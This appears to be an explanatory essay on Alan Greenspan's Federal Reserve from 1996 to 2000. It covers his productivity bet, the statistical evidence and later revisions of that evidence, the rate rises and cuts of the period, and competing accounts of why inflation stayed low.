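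Some research on individual companies supported Greenspan. Anderson and Kliesen cite a study in which Erik Brynjolfsson and Lorin Hitt used data from 1987 to 1991 on several hundred large firms and found that computers earned a return of nearly 50% a year after depreciation. Computers were still a small part of most companies' capital, so even returns that high might not have visibly affected the whole economy. FOMC members very rarely discussed academic papers when they debated policy.

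### The missing productivity of lawyers and doctors

In 1996 Greenspan asked two Fed economists, Larry Slifman and Carol Corrado, to examine the productivity figures sector by sector. Their paper, *Decomposition of Productivity and Unit Costs* (1996), is dated 18 November, eight weeks after the September meeting. The minutes of that meeting already include the paper's main finding, so the FOMC knew of it when it voted.

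They split the national accounts for business outside farming into corporations and everything else. The rest were mostly sole proprietors and partnerships, including many law firms and medical practices. They then divided each group's output by the hours its people worked.

| Sector | Annual growth in output per hour, mid-1990 to mid-1996 |
|---|---|
| Manufacturing companies | 2.3% |
| Other non-financial companies | 1.2% |
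| Unincorporated businesses | −0.5% |
| All business outside farming | 0.9% |

Unincorporated businesses made up a little under a quarter of the total, and their measured productivity had been falling since 1973, but their owners were still earning about the same share of income as before. Businesses that become less productive every year should lose money and eventually close, so it was hard to see how so many had stayed profitable for two decades.

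The figures for individual industries were even stranger. Output per hour in legal services had supposedly fallen by 2.8% a year from 1977 to 1994, which would mean that lawyers in 1994, with word processors and searchable databases, got nearly 40% less done in an hour than lawyers in 1977. The statistics also showed declines of 1.8% a year in health care and 1.3% in car repair.

Slifman and Corrado thought the most likely explanation was a mistake in measuring prices. If a surgeon charges 10% more for an operation that has become 10% better, the price has not risen after adjusting for quality, but statisticians who miss the improvement will record 10% inflation and no increase in output. To test this explanation, the two economists assumed that productivity in the shrinking service industries had been flat instead of falling. This added nearly half a percentage point a year to productivity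 growth in the whole business sector and took the same amount off inflation.

The economists also found signs of missing revenue, which Greenspan's argument about margins required. The national accounts measure the economy in two ways, by adding up spending and by adding up incomes, and the totals should be equal. Between 1993 and mid-1996, incomes had grown faster than spending, changing the gap between the two by more than $100 billion. When the economists used incomes instead of spending, they calculated productivity growth since 1990 at 1.2% a year instead of 0.9%. They doubted that missing revenue could explain much of the weak productivity growth of the previous twenty years, but it may have mattered more in the last three.

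The study's evidence was limited because it calculated the unincorporated sector as a remainder, so any error in the figures for companies would appear there with the opposite sign. The study acknowledged that the price index for companies had probably shifted a small amount of output between the two sectors in the 1990s.

A larger difficulty is that the service-sector error was old. If statisticians had been understating productivity growth by half a point every year since the 1970s, they had been understating the growth of actual and potential output by the same amount, and the output gap would be no different. The staff had also estimated the natural rate of unemployment from how wages and prices behaved over those same years, errors included. To justify lower unemployment than in the past, Greenspan needed productivity to be growing faster than before, or the error to be getting worse.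 The study showed convincingly that the data were poor, but apart from the recent growth in incomes it contained little evidence of a new surge in productivity.

The study was still effective in the debate. According to Anderson and Kliesen, Greenspan had convinced few if any of his colleagues that the productivity figures were wrong before he had it. In a later memoir, he described it as the key research he used against those who wanted an immediate rate rise. At the FOMC's February 1997 meeting, he said the one thing anyone knew about the official productivity data was "that they are wrong".

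### Workers afraid of losing their jobs

Faster productivity growth could let unemployment fall below 5.5% without raising inflation only as long as pay rose more slowly than productivity. When unemployment is low, employers have to compete for the few workers available. If pay rises as fast as productivity, the new technology does not lower unit labour costs, and a shortage of workers can push pay up faster still.

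Greenspan's second argument was that the lag occurred because workers who feared for their jobs would not press for large pay rises, even when unemployment was low. He had made rising job insecurity a main theme of a speech in Chicago in December 1994. In Kliesen and Wheelock's account, workers feared losing their jobs to automation, so the same cause underlay both of his arguments. The minutes put more weight on corporate restructuring and "downsizing", the term companies then used for large-scale job cuts.

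This argument had wider support on the FOMC than the one about productivity. The minutes of all three meetings mention insecurity as a likely reason for modest pay growth. They also mention slower growth in employers' spending on benefits, especially health care.

Members were less sure that the restraint on pay would last. In August they thought it might already be weakening, and by September average hourly earnings were growing considerably faster than a year earlier. An increase in the federal minimum wage was also about to raise labour costs. Workers who fear losing their jobs may accept smaller raises for some time, but they may stop being afraid when they see employers struggling to fill vacancies. If insecurity was the main reason for low inflation, the FOMC had only postponed higher inflation. If productivity was growing faster, the economy could keep growing faster too, although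 workers would eventually expect a share of the gains. In September 1996 both explanations fitted the data on pay and prices, and both supported the same decision at the next meeting.

### What the revised figures show

Statisticians have since substantially revised the productivity figures for the period. Kliesen and Wheelock compare the first published estimates of four-quarter growth with revised ones. *Productivity growth, as seen in 1996* (2026), a post on the blog of FRED, the St. Louis Fed's economic data service, covers a longer period and uses the data available on three different dates.

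| Growth in output per hour | Early figure | Later figures |
|---|---|---|
| Four quarters to the third quarter of 1995 | 3.4% | 1.6% |
| Four quarters to the third quarter of 1996 | 0.4% | 2.5% |
| Yearly average, 1989–95 | 0.89% (September 1996) | 1.40% (February 2000), 1.51% (June 2026) |

Early figures showed that productivity growth had almost stopped by the third quarter of 1996, at 0.4%, but revised figures show that it had sped up by nearly a percentage point. Members at the September meeting had not seen the 0.4% figure, because the quarter still had six days to run. They did have a long record of weak growth, averaging less than 1% a year.

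The revisions came partly from a change in how the national accounts treat software. Until October 1999, the accounts counted software that businesses bought as a cost of production, like electricity. If one firm paid another $1 million for a program, the seller's output and the buyer's cost cancelled out, and GDP stayed the same. The accounts now count the program as an investment, like a machine, so the purchase adds $1 million to GDP without increasing the hours worked at the buyer's firm.

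Counting software raises productivity growth only if software spending grows faster than the rest of the economy. Suppose software is 1% of output and grows by 15% a year, while everything else grows by 2.5%. Counting it then adds about an eighth of a percentage point to annual growth. With these invented but plausible numbers, software would explain about a quarter of the half-point revision for 1989–95. The FRED Blog attributes the revision to software and other statistical changes but does not say how much each contributed.

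The upward revision for 1989–95 confirms Greenspan's view that the official figures were too low, but most of the acceleration came later, and growth of 1.5% a year was unremarkable. The revised figures for 1995 and 1996 support him more strongly, because they show that productivity growth picked up at about the time he was arguing that it had.

Few forecasters expected productivity growth to pick up. Early in 1996 the president's Council of Economic Advisers projected productivity growth of 1.2% a year until 2002. According to Anderson and Kliesen, private forecasters in a regular Philadelphia Fed survey did not raise their long-run estimate until 2000, when it went from 1.5% to about 2.5%.

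### A decision not to raise rates

Greenspan bet that the FOMC could leave its rate at 5.25% even though the staff's estimates of capacity pointed to an increase. He did not ask for a cut, and after early 1996 the FOMC made none until late 1998, when it responded to a financial crisis.

The bet was also small and easy to reverse. Stern wanted only a modest increase, and the FOMC reconsidered the question every five to seven weeks, with its instructions already leaning towards a rise. If inflation had picked up that autumn, the Fed would have raised rates a few months late, leaving them perhaps half a percentage point too low in the meantime. That could have been harmful if the public had begun to expect higher inflation, as Stern's side feared, but it was a much smaller risk than cutting rates in anticipation of productivity gains.

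While the Fed held its rate steady, falling inflation raised the real policy rate, which made policy tighter. The real rate reached about 3% in 1997, partly because the FOMC raised its rate by a quarter of a point that March, when the Fed's staff still doubted that computers had made productivity grow faster. Kliesen and Wheelock point out that the real rate had peaked at the same level during the tightening of 1994–95, and they describe policy from 1996 to 1998 as relatively tight. They add that estimates of the neutral rate were higher in the 1990s than they are now, so a real rate of 3% restrained the economy less than it would today.

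## The rate rises of 1997 and 1999–2000

Popular accounts of Greenspan's bet usually end with the hold of 1996. Kevin Warsh, whom President Trump chose in January 2026 to lead the Fed, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent both want a repeat of the 1990s. In Wiseman's *’90s nostalgia seizes the Fed and White House* (2026), the economist Dario Perkins complains that they talk only about the Greenspan of 1995–96 and overlook the Greenspan of 1999–2000. Between the hold and the middle of 2000, the FOMC raised its rate seven times and cut it three times, and none of the cuts was a response to higher productivity.

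| Federal Reserve statement of | New rate | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|
| 25 March 1997 | 5.5% | Persistently strong demand and a growing risk of inflation |
| 29 September 1998 | 5.25% | Weaker foreign economies and tighter financial conditions |
| 15 October 1998 | 5% | Cautious lenders and unsettled markets |
| 17 November 1998 | 4.75% | Unusual strains still present in markets |
| 30 June 1999 | 5% | Much of the financial strain had eased |
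| 24 August 1999 | 5.25% | Calmer markets, strong demand and very tight labour markets |
| 16 November 1999 | 5.5% | Growth above potential and fewer people left to hire |
| 2 February 2000 | 5.75% | Demand likely to outgrow supply despite higher productivity |
| 21 March 2000 | 6% | Essentially the same as in February |
| 16 May 2000 | 6.5% | Demand outgrowing even the rapid gains in supply |

### The rise of March 1997

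When the FOMC raised its rate in March 1997, unemployment was 5.3%, the same as its average in the second half of 1996, and core inflation was a little lower than a year earlier. But demand had grown faster than members expected. According to the Federal Reserve's minutes, members saw no sign of rising inflation in the price data but thought that continued rapid growth would eventually cause it. They also thought that households might be spending some of their stock market gains, and that workers might be becoming less afraid of losing their jobs.

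Core inflation drifted lower through 1997, while unemployment fell to 4.7% by December. Consumer prices had been rising by around 3% a year in 1996, so the policy rate of 5.25% was then a real rate of roughly 2.25%. In 1997 the real rate rose to about 3%, according to the St. Louis Fed. A quarter point of that increase came from the FOMC's rate rise, and about half a point came from falling inflation, which the FOMC did not offset.

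Under the Taylor rule, a half-point fall in inflation justifies cutting interest rates by 0.75 points. The fall in unemployment during 1997 would justify raising them by about 0.6 points, but only if the natural rate of unemployment had stayed the same. Someone who believed that new technology had lowered the natural rate by as much as unemployment fell therefore had a case for cutting rates in 1997, but Greenspan's FOMC never acted on it.

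### The Russian default and the cuts of 1998

The rate stayed at 5.5% for eighteen months. In March 1998 the FOMC was leaning towards another rise. Then, in mid-August, Russia devalued its currency and stopped paying some of its debts. Investors around the world sold risky assets and bought US government bonds. Borrowing costs rose sharply for weaker American companies, share prices fell, and some large banks tightened their lending terms. Kliesen and Wheelock also attribute the rate cuts that followed to the Asian debt crisis and the collapse of Long-Term Capital Management, a heavily indebted hedge fund.

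The FOMC began cutting rates before the crisis had done visible damage at home, and took 0.75 points off the policy rate in seven weeks. Unemployment was 4.5%, and at the September meeting members saw few signs of weakness in consumer or business spending, but they feared that costlier credit and lower share prices would soon slow both. In the Federal Reserve's minutes, faster productivity growth appears only as one of several reasons to expect low inflation, alongside cheaper imports and spare factory capacity. It made the cuts look safer, but the crisis was the reason for them.

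### How Greenspan's argument changed

At the June 1998 meeting, two months before the Russian default, Greenspan described the mechanism that later led him to raise rates. Anderson and Kliesen quote his remarks from the transcript. Greenspan said forecasters had missed the rise in productivity, which was lowering costs and raising share prices, so they had predicted too much inflation and too little spending. Investors who saw productivity accelerating expected higher profits and paid more for shares, and shareholders then spent more. At the time, he called this a "virtuous circle".

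A standard formula for valuing shares shows why expectations can have such large effects. Suppose a share will pay $4 next year, investors want a return of 8%, and they expect the payment to grow by 4% a year. The share is worth 4 ÷ (0.08 − 0.04), or $100. If they come to expect growth of 5%, its value rises to $133 before the company has produced anything extra. The required return would then have to rise to 9% to bring the price back to $100.

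In the late 1990s the Fed's staff simulated a productivity surge much like the one the Chicago Fed simulated in 2026. They found that inflation would fall only temporarily and that real interest rates would have to rise, because demand would grow sooner than supply. Alfred Broaddus, president of the Richmond Fed, used this reasoning at the May 1999 meeting to argue for an immediate rate rise. Spending by American households and firms had grown at an annual rate of 7.5% in the first quarter, faster than any plausible estimate of what the economy could sustain.

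Greenspan wanted to wait. He pointed out that productivity gains were holding down unit labour costs, and even in August, when he proposed a quarter-point rise, he said there was no real evidence of higher inflation. In October he defended the boom again. The staff's forecasts assumed that productivity would grow at a constant rate, but he reckoned the rate had been rising by about half a point each year since early 1997. When capacity grows faster each year, an economy can grow at a pace that would once have meant overheating. He conceded that this only postponed the problem, because employers would eventually run out of people to hire and pay would rise faster than productivity.

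By November Greenspan was stressing the danger of accelerating productivity more than its benefit. He told the FOMC that it did not make for a stable economy, because it raised share prices and people with more wealth saved less of their income. He made the case publicly in a New York speech in January 2000, *Technology and the economy* (Greenspan, 2000), and described the wealth effect as "increased purchasing from future income". Demand and supply would grow together if people spent only the extra income that productivity brought them, but shareholders were also spending income that the economy had not yet produced.

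He quantified this the following month in testimony to Congress, *The Federal Reserve's semiannual report on the economy and monetary policy* (Greenspan, 2000). He estimated that households eventually spent perhaps three to four cents of each extra dollar of stock market wealth, and that capital gains had added about one percentage point a year to the growth of US spending over the previous five years. In an economy of nearly $10 trillion, that implies roughly $3 trillion of new wealth every year. The boost to growth would end as soon as share prices stopped climbing so fast, even if they did not fall.

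Greenspan said that more imports and more workers, many of them immigrants, had each met about half of the extra demand. This explains how he could think that demand had been excessive for years without causing inflation. Neither source of supply could last indefinitely, because imports depended on foreigners' willingness to keep investing in the United States and the number of people available for work was shrinking.

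The size of the wealth effect was the weakest part of the argument. Anderson and Kliesen found no evidence for such a strong effect in the material the FOMC received. Greenspan told the committee that economists at the New York Fed and the Board disagreed about it, and in his January speech he acknowledged that estimates varied widely. The fall in household saving was consistent with his account, but households may also have saved less because jobs were plentiful and they expected their pay to rise.

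### Six rises in eleven months

The first three rises, from June to November 1999, only reversed the cuts of 1998. They returned the policy rate to 5.5%, its level before the Russian default, although unemployment was now lower and the economy was growing faster. Only the rises between February and May 2000, which totalled one percentage point, took the rate above that level.

Investors were not worried at first. When the FOMC raised the rate in June, it signalled that it had no plans for more increases, and the Dow Jones share index rose 1.4% that day. The Los Angeles Times' *Fed Raises Rates Modestly, Signals Neutral Stance* (1999) reported that some analysts found this message hard to reconcile with the Fed's earlier warnings about inflation. The FOMC raised the rate again eight weeks later.

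The FOMC's public explanations changed along with Greenspan's. In June 1999 it credited productivity growth with containing inflation. By February 2000 it feared that demand would outgrow supply even after allowing for the "pronounced rise in productivity growth". Over roughly the same period, while the FOMC was raising rates, its staff increased their estimate of trend productivity growth from 2.25% a year to 3%.

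The FOMC voted unanimously for a quarter-point rise in February 2000, but some members had argued for half a point, according to CNN Money's *A 1/2-point Feb. rate hike?* (2000). Greenspan warned at that meeting that moving too aggressively could "crack" the stock market. He also said that the wealth effect had to end, and that this would happen only if investors discounted future profits at a higher rate. In April he said publicly that the Fed did not target share prices, as CNN Money's *Fed not targeting stocks* (2000) reported. The two positions are compatible if the FOMC had no particular level of share prices in mind, but he clearly expected higher rates to work partly by slowing the growth in share prices.

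When the FOMC raised its rate by half a point in May 2000, Greenspan argued that productivity was still accelerating and that real interest rates therefore had to rise. The staff estimated that productivity had grown at an annual rate of only 1.5% in the first quarter. Greenspan said he didn't believe this "for a fraction of a second", because profit margins were still widening, and he cited income data that implied growth of 6%. In 1996 he had also rejected a low productivity figure on the evidence of profits, but had concluded that the FOMC could leave its rate alone.

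### Inflation, the crash and the recession

Core consumer price inflation rose modestly, from 2.1% in 1999 to 2.4% in 2000 and 2.7% in 2001. Anderson and Kliesen describe a much larger increase, from 1–2% before mid-1999 to 3–4% between early 2000 and mid-2001. But their figures match the overall consumer price index, which includes energy, and oil prices had risen steeply. Tight labour markets may have pushed core inflation up, as the FOMC had expected, but higher energy costs would also have fed into other prices.

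The Nasdaq index, which contained most of the new technology companies, gained 86% in 1999 and peaked on 10 March 2000, when the policy rate was 5.75%. By October 2002 it had fallen 78%, and the broader S&P 500 had fallen by about half.

The economy slowed in the second half of 2000 and was in recession from March to November 2001. The FOMC made its first cut on 3 January 2001, after weak reports on employment, retail sales, profits and housing. By the end of the year the rate was 1.75%. It reached 1% in June 2003 and stayed there for a year.

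Productivity growth usually weakens in a recession, but this time it increased. Anderson and Kliesen say this removed the remaining doubts that the acceleration was real. Klein (2026), in *AI, Productivity, and Rates*, says the productivity boom began in about 1996 and lasted about eight years, after which growth returned to its old rate but the economy kept the gains in output per hour. Greenspan and investors had been right that the technology would raise productivity, but investors had paid far too much for the profits they expected from it.

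### Did the Fed tighten too late?

Klein sees good reasons to think policy was too loose during the boom. He thinks this made the investment surge less sustainable and contributed to the housing bubble of the following decade. Some members of the FOMC had wanted to raise rates sooner. In early 1999 William Poole, president of the St. Louis Fed, said the turmoil that had prompted the 1998 cuts seemed mostly over and that the FOMC should start tightening that spring. In May, Laurence Meyer questioned whether the committee should keep all of the cuts when the forecast that had justified them had proved wrong.

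Greenspan later gave this criticism some support. In a speech that the Federal Reserve published in April 2000, he said that demand had been growing noticeably faster than potential supply for four years. By that account, the imbalance began around the time of the 1996 hold, more than three years before the FOMC first raised its rate in response to the boom in share prices. The Independent reported that he had also warned Congress in 1999 that euphoria could push share prices to "unsupportable" levels.

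The Fed's defenders can reply that the real policy rate was already high and core inflation was close to 2%. Slightly earlier rises also probably would not have stopped the bubble. Undoing the 1998 cuts six months sooner would have made short-term interest rates 0.75 points higher for half a year. Someone holding shares with borrowed money would have paid less than 0.4% of the shares' value in extra interest, which is trivial next to a gain of 86%. An earlier rise would have had much effect only if it had changed investors' expectations of profits or future interest rates.

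Raising rates earlier might have restrained share prices. If investors took the 1998 cuts as a promise that the Fed would rescue them from any large fall in share prices, leaving the cuts in place until June 1999 would have encouraged them to take more risk. But the FOMC would then have been raising rates mainly because of share prices, when Greenspan admitted he did not know whether they were too high. In his January 2000 speech, he said that people looking back from 2010 might see a once-in-a-century burst of innovation, a speculative bubble, or elements of both.

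The link to the housing bubble is weaker still. The policy rate was 6.5% when the technology boom ended, and the Fed cut it to very low levels only afterwards, in response to the recession and falling inflation. Loose policy in the 1990s could have contributed only indirectly, by making the technology crash and the later rate cuts larger.

### Did the Fed tighten too much?

The opposite complaint is that the FOMC raised rates to fight inflation that hardly appeared, and so helped to end the boom. Edward Gramlich, a Federal Reserve governor, warned his colleagues at the June 2000 meeting against raising rates too far. He put long-run core inflation at about 2% and the long-run real interest rate at about 4%, based partly on the prices of inflation-protected bonds. Together these implied a policy rate of 6% for an economy in balance. The actual rate was 6.5%, half a point tighter, so he thought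 the FOMC might have done enough. He was still content to leave the rate at 6.5%, and thought a recession unlikely while investment was so strong.

The Taylor rule shows how much depends on his estimate of r*. With inflation at 2% and unemployment at about 4%, it gives the following rates:

| | Natural rate of unemployment 4% | Natural rate of unemployment 5% |
|---|---|---|
| r* of 2% | 4% | 5% |
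| r* of 4% | 6% | 7% |

The Fed's 6.5% rate was reasonable if r* was 4%, but at least 1.5 points too high if r* was still 2%, as in Taylor's original formula. Gramlich's figure was probably somewhat high for a short-term rate, because bond yields usually include compensation for tying up money for years. But the boom gave good reasons to think that r* had risen well above 2%, and in charts from 2004 the Fed's staff also put it above its historical average until the recession.

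The strength of business investment is some evidence that rates were not too high in the summer of 2000. In August, David Stockton, by then the Fed's research director, told the FOMC that household spending was slowing but that investment in equipment and software was still surging, with few signs that higher long-term rates had reduced it. This makes it hard to blame the rate rises alone for the later collapse in investment, although rate rises usually take many months to have their full effect. Many firms had also bought more equipment than they turned out to need.

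The case against the FOMC is stronger for the months after May. As share prices fell, the wealth effect weakened and investors expected less from new technology, so r* was probably falling. A rate that was right in the spring could have been much too high by the autumn. The staff missed the change, and in August they raised their estimate of trend productivity growth again, to 3.75% for 2001, and forecast economic growth of 4% that year. The FOMC kept the rate at 6.5% until January, almost ten months after the Nasdaq's peak. At the end of that month Greenspan told his colleagues that companies with better information now cut production and investment much faster than before, and that the Fed would have to move faster too.

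## Why inflation stayed low in the late 1990s

US unemployment averaged 4.0% in 2000, far below the 5.5% to 6% that the Fed's staff had thought sustainable in 1996, yet core inflation was only 2.4%. These figures support Greenspan's view of productivity but don't prove it, because some of the other things that can keep inflation low were happening at the same time.

Forecasting errors indicate how surprising the outcome was. *Monetary Policy When Potential Output Is Uncertain* (Gorodnichenko and Shapiro, 2006) compares actual growth and inflation with the predictions business economists made in the Blue Chip survey at the start of each year. It also calculates what a simple Phillips curve, the statistical relationship in which inflation tends to rise when unemployment is low, would have predicted.

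| Actual figure minus forecast, in percentage points | 1996 | 1997 | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economic growth, Blue Chip | +1.1 | +1.8 | +2.2 | +1.8 | +0.2 |
| Inflation, Blue Chip | −0.7 | −0.7 | −1.1 | −0.1 | +0.6 |
| Inflation, simple Phillips curve | −0.8 | −0.6 | −1.3 | −0.1 | −0.1 |

For three years inflation was roughly a percentage point lower than forecasters expected, even though the economy grew much faster than they expected. By 1999 they had stopped overestimating inflation, probably because they had got used to it being low.

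### Pay that lagged behind productivity

One explanation, suggested by Laurence Ball and Robert Moffitt in *Productivity Growth and the Phillips Curve* (2001), is that workers judge a pay rise by what they are used to. If real pay (pay after inflation) has grown by 1.5% a year for a long time, workers see 1.5% as normal and take years to start asking for more. So when productivity growth speeds up, pay lags behind, unit labour costs rise more slowly, and so do prices.

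A simplified version of the idea, with invented numbers, looks like this:

**inflation = expected inflation − (productivity growth − customary growth in real pay) − 0.5 × (unemployment − 6)**

When productivity and the pay workers regard as normal both grow by 1.5%, the natural rate of unemployment is 6%. If productivity growth rises to 2.5%, inflation at 6% unemployment is one point lower than people expected. Alternatively, unemployment can fall to 4% without raising inflation, so the natural rate is now 4%. Once workers come to regard pay growth of 2.5% as normal, the natural rate returns to 6%, even if productivity is still growing by 2.5%.

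The theory also fits the 1970s, when productivity growth slowed, workers kept expecting raises as large as before, and inflation and unemployment both rose. *The NAIRU in Theory and Practice* (Ball and Mankiw, 2002) calls the acceleration in productivity the "most promising" explanation for the fall in the natural rate of unemployment in the 1990s.

The explanation's main weakness is that no statistic records what workers consider a normal raise, so Ball and Moffitt had to infer it from past pay. Trend productivity growth in the United States also changed sharply only about twice between 1960 and 2000, so the evidence comes mostly from two episodes, however many quarters of data the equation uses. Oil prices rose sharply during the first episode and slumped for a while during the second, which makes it hard to know how much of the change in inflation was due to pay.

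Workers' fear of losing their jobs could also have kept pay down, as Greenspan argued in 1996. Frightened workers accept smaller raises than they are used to, whereas in Ball and Moffitt's theory workers get their usual raises. In either case, pay would have grown more slowly than productivity.

### A strong dollar and other good luck

In *The Fabulous Decade*, Alan Blinder, a former vice chair of the Fed, and Janet Yellen give more weight to luck. They credit good monetary and fiscal policy along with "a harvest of good luck", which included a rising dollar, cheaper oil and other imports, falling computer prices, slower growth in health costs, and changes to the consumer price index. They used two large models of the US economy, one of them the Fed's own, to estimate the effects of some of these developments. *Good Policies and Good Luck*, Heilemann's (2002) review of the book, collects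 the results in a single table, which is the source of the figures here.

| Estimated effect, in percentage points | Inflation, 1996 | Inflation, 1999 | Unemployment, 1999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monetary and fiscal policy | +1.1 | not listed | not listed |
| Wage behaviour | −1.0 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
| Stronger dollar | −0.4 | −1.2 | +1.8 |
| Oil prices | +0.3 | 0.0 | −0.3 |
| Faster productivity growth | −0.6 | −0.7 | −0.7 |
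| Total | −0.6 | −2.6 | +0.1 |

Higher energy prices added to inflation in 1996, and oil had no effect on it in 1999. Over the 1990s as a whole, food and energy took about 0.2 points a year off consumer price inflation, after adding 0.6 points a year in the 1970s. The Fed was lucky mainly in avoiding another oil shock like those of the 1970s. Employ America's *The Dream of the 90s Part IV* argues that this mattered because the FOMC was ready to treat fast growth and low unemployment as signs of coming inflation. If prices had started rising faster for any reason, the committee would probably have raised rates and might have ended the boom.

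The dollar had the largest effect in 1999. A stronger dollar makes imports cheaper, which lowers inflation directly and forces American competitors to keep their prices down. It also takes sales away from American exporters, and in the simulations this raised unemployment by 1.8 points. The strong dollar therefore reduced the need for higher interest rates, but it makes the period's low unemployment harder to explain.

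Taken literally, the figures imply that unemployment in 1999 would have been about 2.4% instead of 4.2% without the stronger dollar. The Fed would almost certainly have raised rates long before unemployment fell that low.

Productivity is also hard to separate from luck. Computer prices fell largely because productivity grew rapidly in the computer industry. Foreigners bought dollars to invest in the American technology boom, which helped push the dollar up. Blinder and Yellen count the acceleration in productivity as the most important piece of luck, so by their definition it was lucky even if an economist had correctly predicted it.

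The changes to the price index are a poor explanation for low inflation, and CEPR, a Washington think tank, objects to including them. A new method can lower recorded inflation without lowering any prices, so it cannot explain why firms did not raise their prices faster. The changes may have had a small indirect effect, because some pay and benefits rise automatically with the index.

Blinder later wrote in The American Prospect that the favourable shocks occurred between 1995 and 1998. That fits the forecasting errors well, since inflation stopped surprising forecasters in 1999. But core inflation rose only modestly in 1999 and 2000, and CEPR attributes almost all of the increase in overall inflation in those years to oil. If the shocks had been the whole explanation for low inflation, inflation should have risen sharply when they ended.

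Heilemann concludes from the simulations that luck accounted for nearly all of the fall in inflation during the decade, and policy for about three quarters of the extra growth. But he distrusts the models because they assume that consumers, investors and firms kept behaving as before. He also asks whether the Fed model that Blinder and Yellen used was the one that had produced the Fed's persistently wrong forecasts.

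### A natural rate that fell with unemployment

If the natural rate of unemployment fell along with actual unemployment, the economy was not overheating and the Fed had no reason to raise rates much. *The Fed and the New Economy* (Ball and Tchaidze, 2002) tested whether this could explain the Fed's behaviour. Journalists and some economists thought Greenspan had departed from his usual practice because he recognised that the economy had changed, but N. Gregory Mankiw had argued that a simple formula accounted for Greenspan's decisions and left little room for special judgement.

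Ball and Tchaidze estimated such a formula from the Fed's decisions between late 1987 and 1995. The Fed had typically raised its rate by 1.4 to 1.6 points when inflation rose by one point, and cut it by 1.6 to 2 points when unemployment rose by one point. These two variables explained 94% of the variation in the policy rate. After 1995 the formula no longer matched the Fed's decisions. The rate it gave kept rising as unemployment fell, and in early 1999 the actual rate was 2.36 points lower.

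The two economists then replaced unemployment with the difference between unemployment and the natural rate, using estimates of the natural rate by Robert Gordon and by Douglas Staiger, James Stock and Mark Watson. The average of these estimates was 6.09% until the end of 1994 and fell to 4.84% by the end of 2000. Because the Fed usually moved its policy rate by 1.6 to 2 points for each point of unemployment, this fall of 1.25 points justifies a rate 2 to 2.5 points lower, which is about as large as the whole discrepancy. With this adjustment, policy in the late 1990s looks ordinary, or even slightly tighter than the Fed's earlier behaviour would have implied.

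Ball and Tchaidze infer that future central bankers could repeat the success without Greenspan's talents. The estimates they used of the natural rate of unemployment relied only on unemployment and inflation data, not on interviews with business leaders or obscure industry statistics. They also found that the Fed, like outside economists, had underestimated how far the natural rate was falling.

Ball and Tchaidze's statistical tests still found a change in the Fed's behaviour after 1995, though a much smaller one. They also had only seven estimates of the natural rate from the two research groups for the years after 1993, and drew straight lines between them. They call these real-time estimates because each relies only on data up to its own date, but the last one comes from research still in progress in 2002, so the FOMC could not have read it in 2000. Government agencies' annual estimates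 also fell, which makes this less of a problem.

The explanation also fits the later years better than 1996. In mid-1996 the average estimate was still about 5.6%, within the range the Fed's staff were using. Most of the fall in the estimate came later, when the Fed was already holding rates steady.

Saying that inflation stayed low because the natural rate of unemployment fell is close to circular, since economists lower their estimate of that rate when unemployment falls and inflation does not rise. A central bank can use the estimate to judge how low unemployment could have gone without raising inflation, but something else, such as lagging pay, must explain why the natural rate fell.

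The natural rate may not have fallen as far as these estimates suggest. Del Negro (2020) finds that goods-price inflation has responded much less to the business cycle since 1990, and that the response of wage inflation has also weakened, but by less. Suppose unemployment is two points below the natural rate for a year. If each point adds 0.5 points to inflation, inflation rises by one point, but if each adds only 0.1, it rises by 0.2, which is easy to miss. The Fed could then have overestimated the economy's capacity without causing much inflation. Inflation may have become less responsive, though, because people had more confidence in the Fed.

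### A promise to undo mistakes

Gorodnichenko and Shapiro wanted to know why people who did not share Greenspan's optimism did not expect higher inflation. Forecasters kept underestimating growth in the late 1990s, so plenty of people seem to have doubted that capacity had expanded. Such doubts can raise inflation because many firms set prices months in advance. A firm that thinks the central bank is overheating the economy expects its costs and its competitors' prices to rise, so it raises its own price now. If enough firms do this, inflation rises even if the central bank is right about capacity.

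They argue that inflation stayed low because people trusted the Fed to reverse its mistakes. They model this trust as a price-level target. If a central bank with a 2% inflation target lets inflation reach 4% for a year, it then tries to bring inflation back to 2%, and prices stay permanently higher than they would have been. A central bank with a price-level target instead aims for a path along which prices rise by 2% a year, so after an overshoot it has to keep inflation below 2% until prices return to that path.

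| End of year | Target path | Inflation target | Price-level target, corrected over two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 102 | 104 (inflation 4%) | 104 (inflation 4%) |
| 2 | 104.04 | 106.08 (2%) | 105.05 (1%) |
| 3 | 106.12 | 108.20 (2%) | 106.12 (1%) |

Suppose a firm sets its price at the start of the first year and expects the central bank to make this mistake. Under the inflation target, it expects other prices to be 8.2% higher after three years. Under the price-level target, it expects them to be 6.1% higher, the same as without the mistake, so it has less reason to raise its own price at once. When most firms believe the bank will meet the price-level target, the overshoot never reaches two points and the bank has little to undo. It can do so with a period of inflation below 2%, without making prices fall.

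Gorodnichenko and Shapiro simulated a permanent 1% increase in potential output that the central bank correctly recognises. The public makes its own statistical estimate and attributes part of the change to temporary causes, but it knows what the bank believes and how the bank sets rates. The simulation includes an intermediate policy in which the bank stops trying to correct 10% of any remaining price-level error each quarter.

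| Policy | Prices after one quarter | Prices in the long run | Output after one quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inflation target | +0.40% | +0.91% | +0.61% |
| Partial price-level target | +0.01% | +0.07% | +0.78% |
| Strict price-level target | −0.07% | No change | +0.82% |

The bank with an inflation target also had to raise its interest rate considerably, while the other two barely moved theirs. Output rose faster towards its new potential under the price-level targets. So in this model, a bank that has promised to correct its errors can act on its optimism before it has convinced anyone else.

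The result depends on people looking ahead. When half of households and firms based their expectations on the past, the immediate rise in prices was 0.11% under the inflation target and 0.02% under the partial price-level target, so the promise made less difference. If nobody looks ahead, a price-level target does harm, because the central bank has to slow the economy after every overshoot without help from expectations.

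Gorodnichenko and Shapiro argue that the FOMC behaved roughly as if it had a price-level target, though it never announced one and they do not claim that it followed one. They estimated how strongly past inflation errors affected the policy rate. Between 1955 and 1979, the Fed ignored almost all of an error after a year, but between 1982 and 2003 it still responded to a little over 40% of it. They also found that when consumer prices rose by 0.1% more than forecasters had expected, most of the unexpected rise was reversed within about a year.

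Both findings have other possible explanations. The two economists acknowledge that a central bank that responds cautiously to unreliable data can follow the same estimated rule. Temporary errors in the price index would also reverse without any action by the Fed.

They also counted words in speeches and writings, and found that Greenspan used words about prices more often than words about inflation, unlike Blinder and the later Fed chairman Ben Bernanke. This evidence is weak because the count includes every use of "price", and Bernanke's highest score for price words came from a speech about oil.

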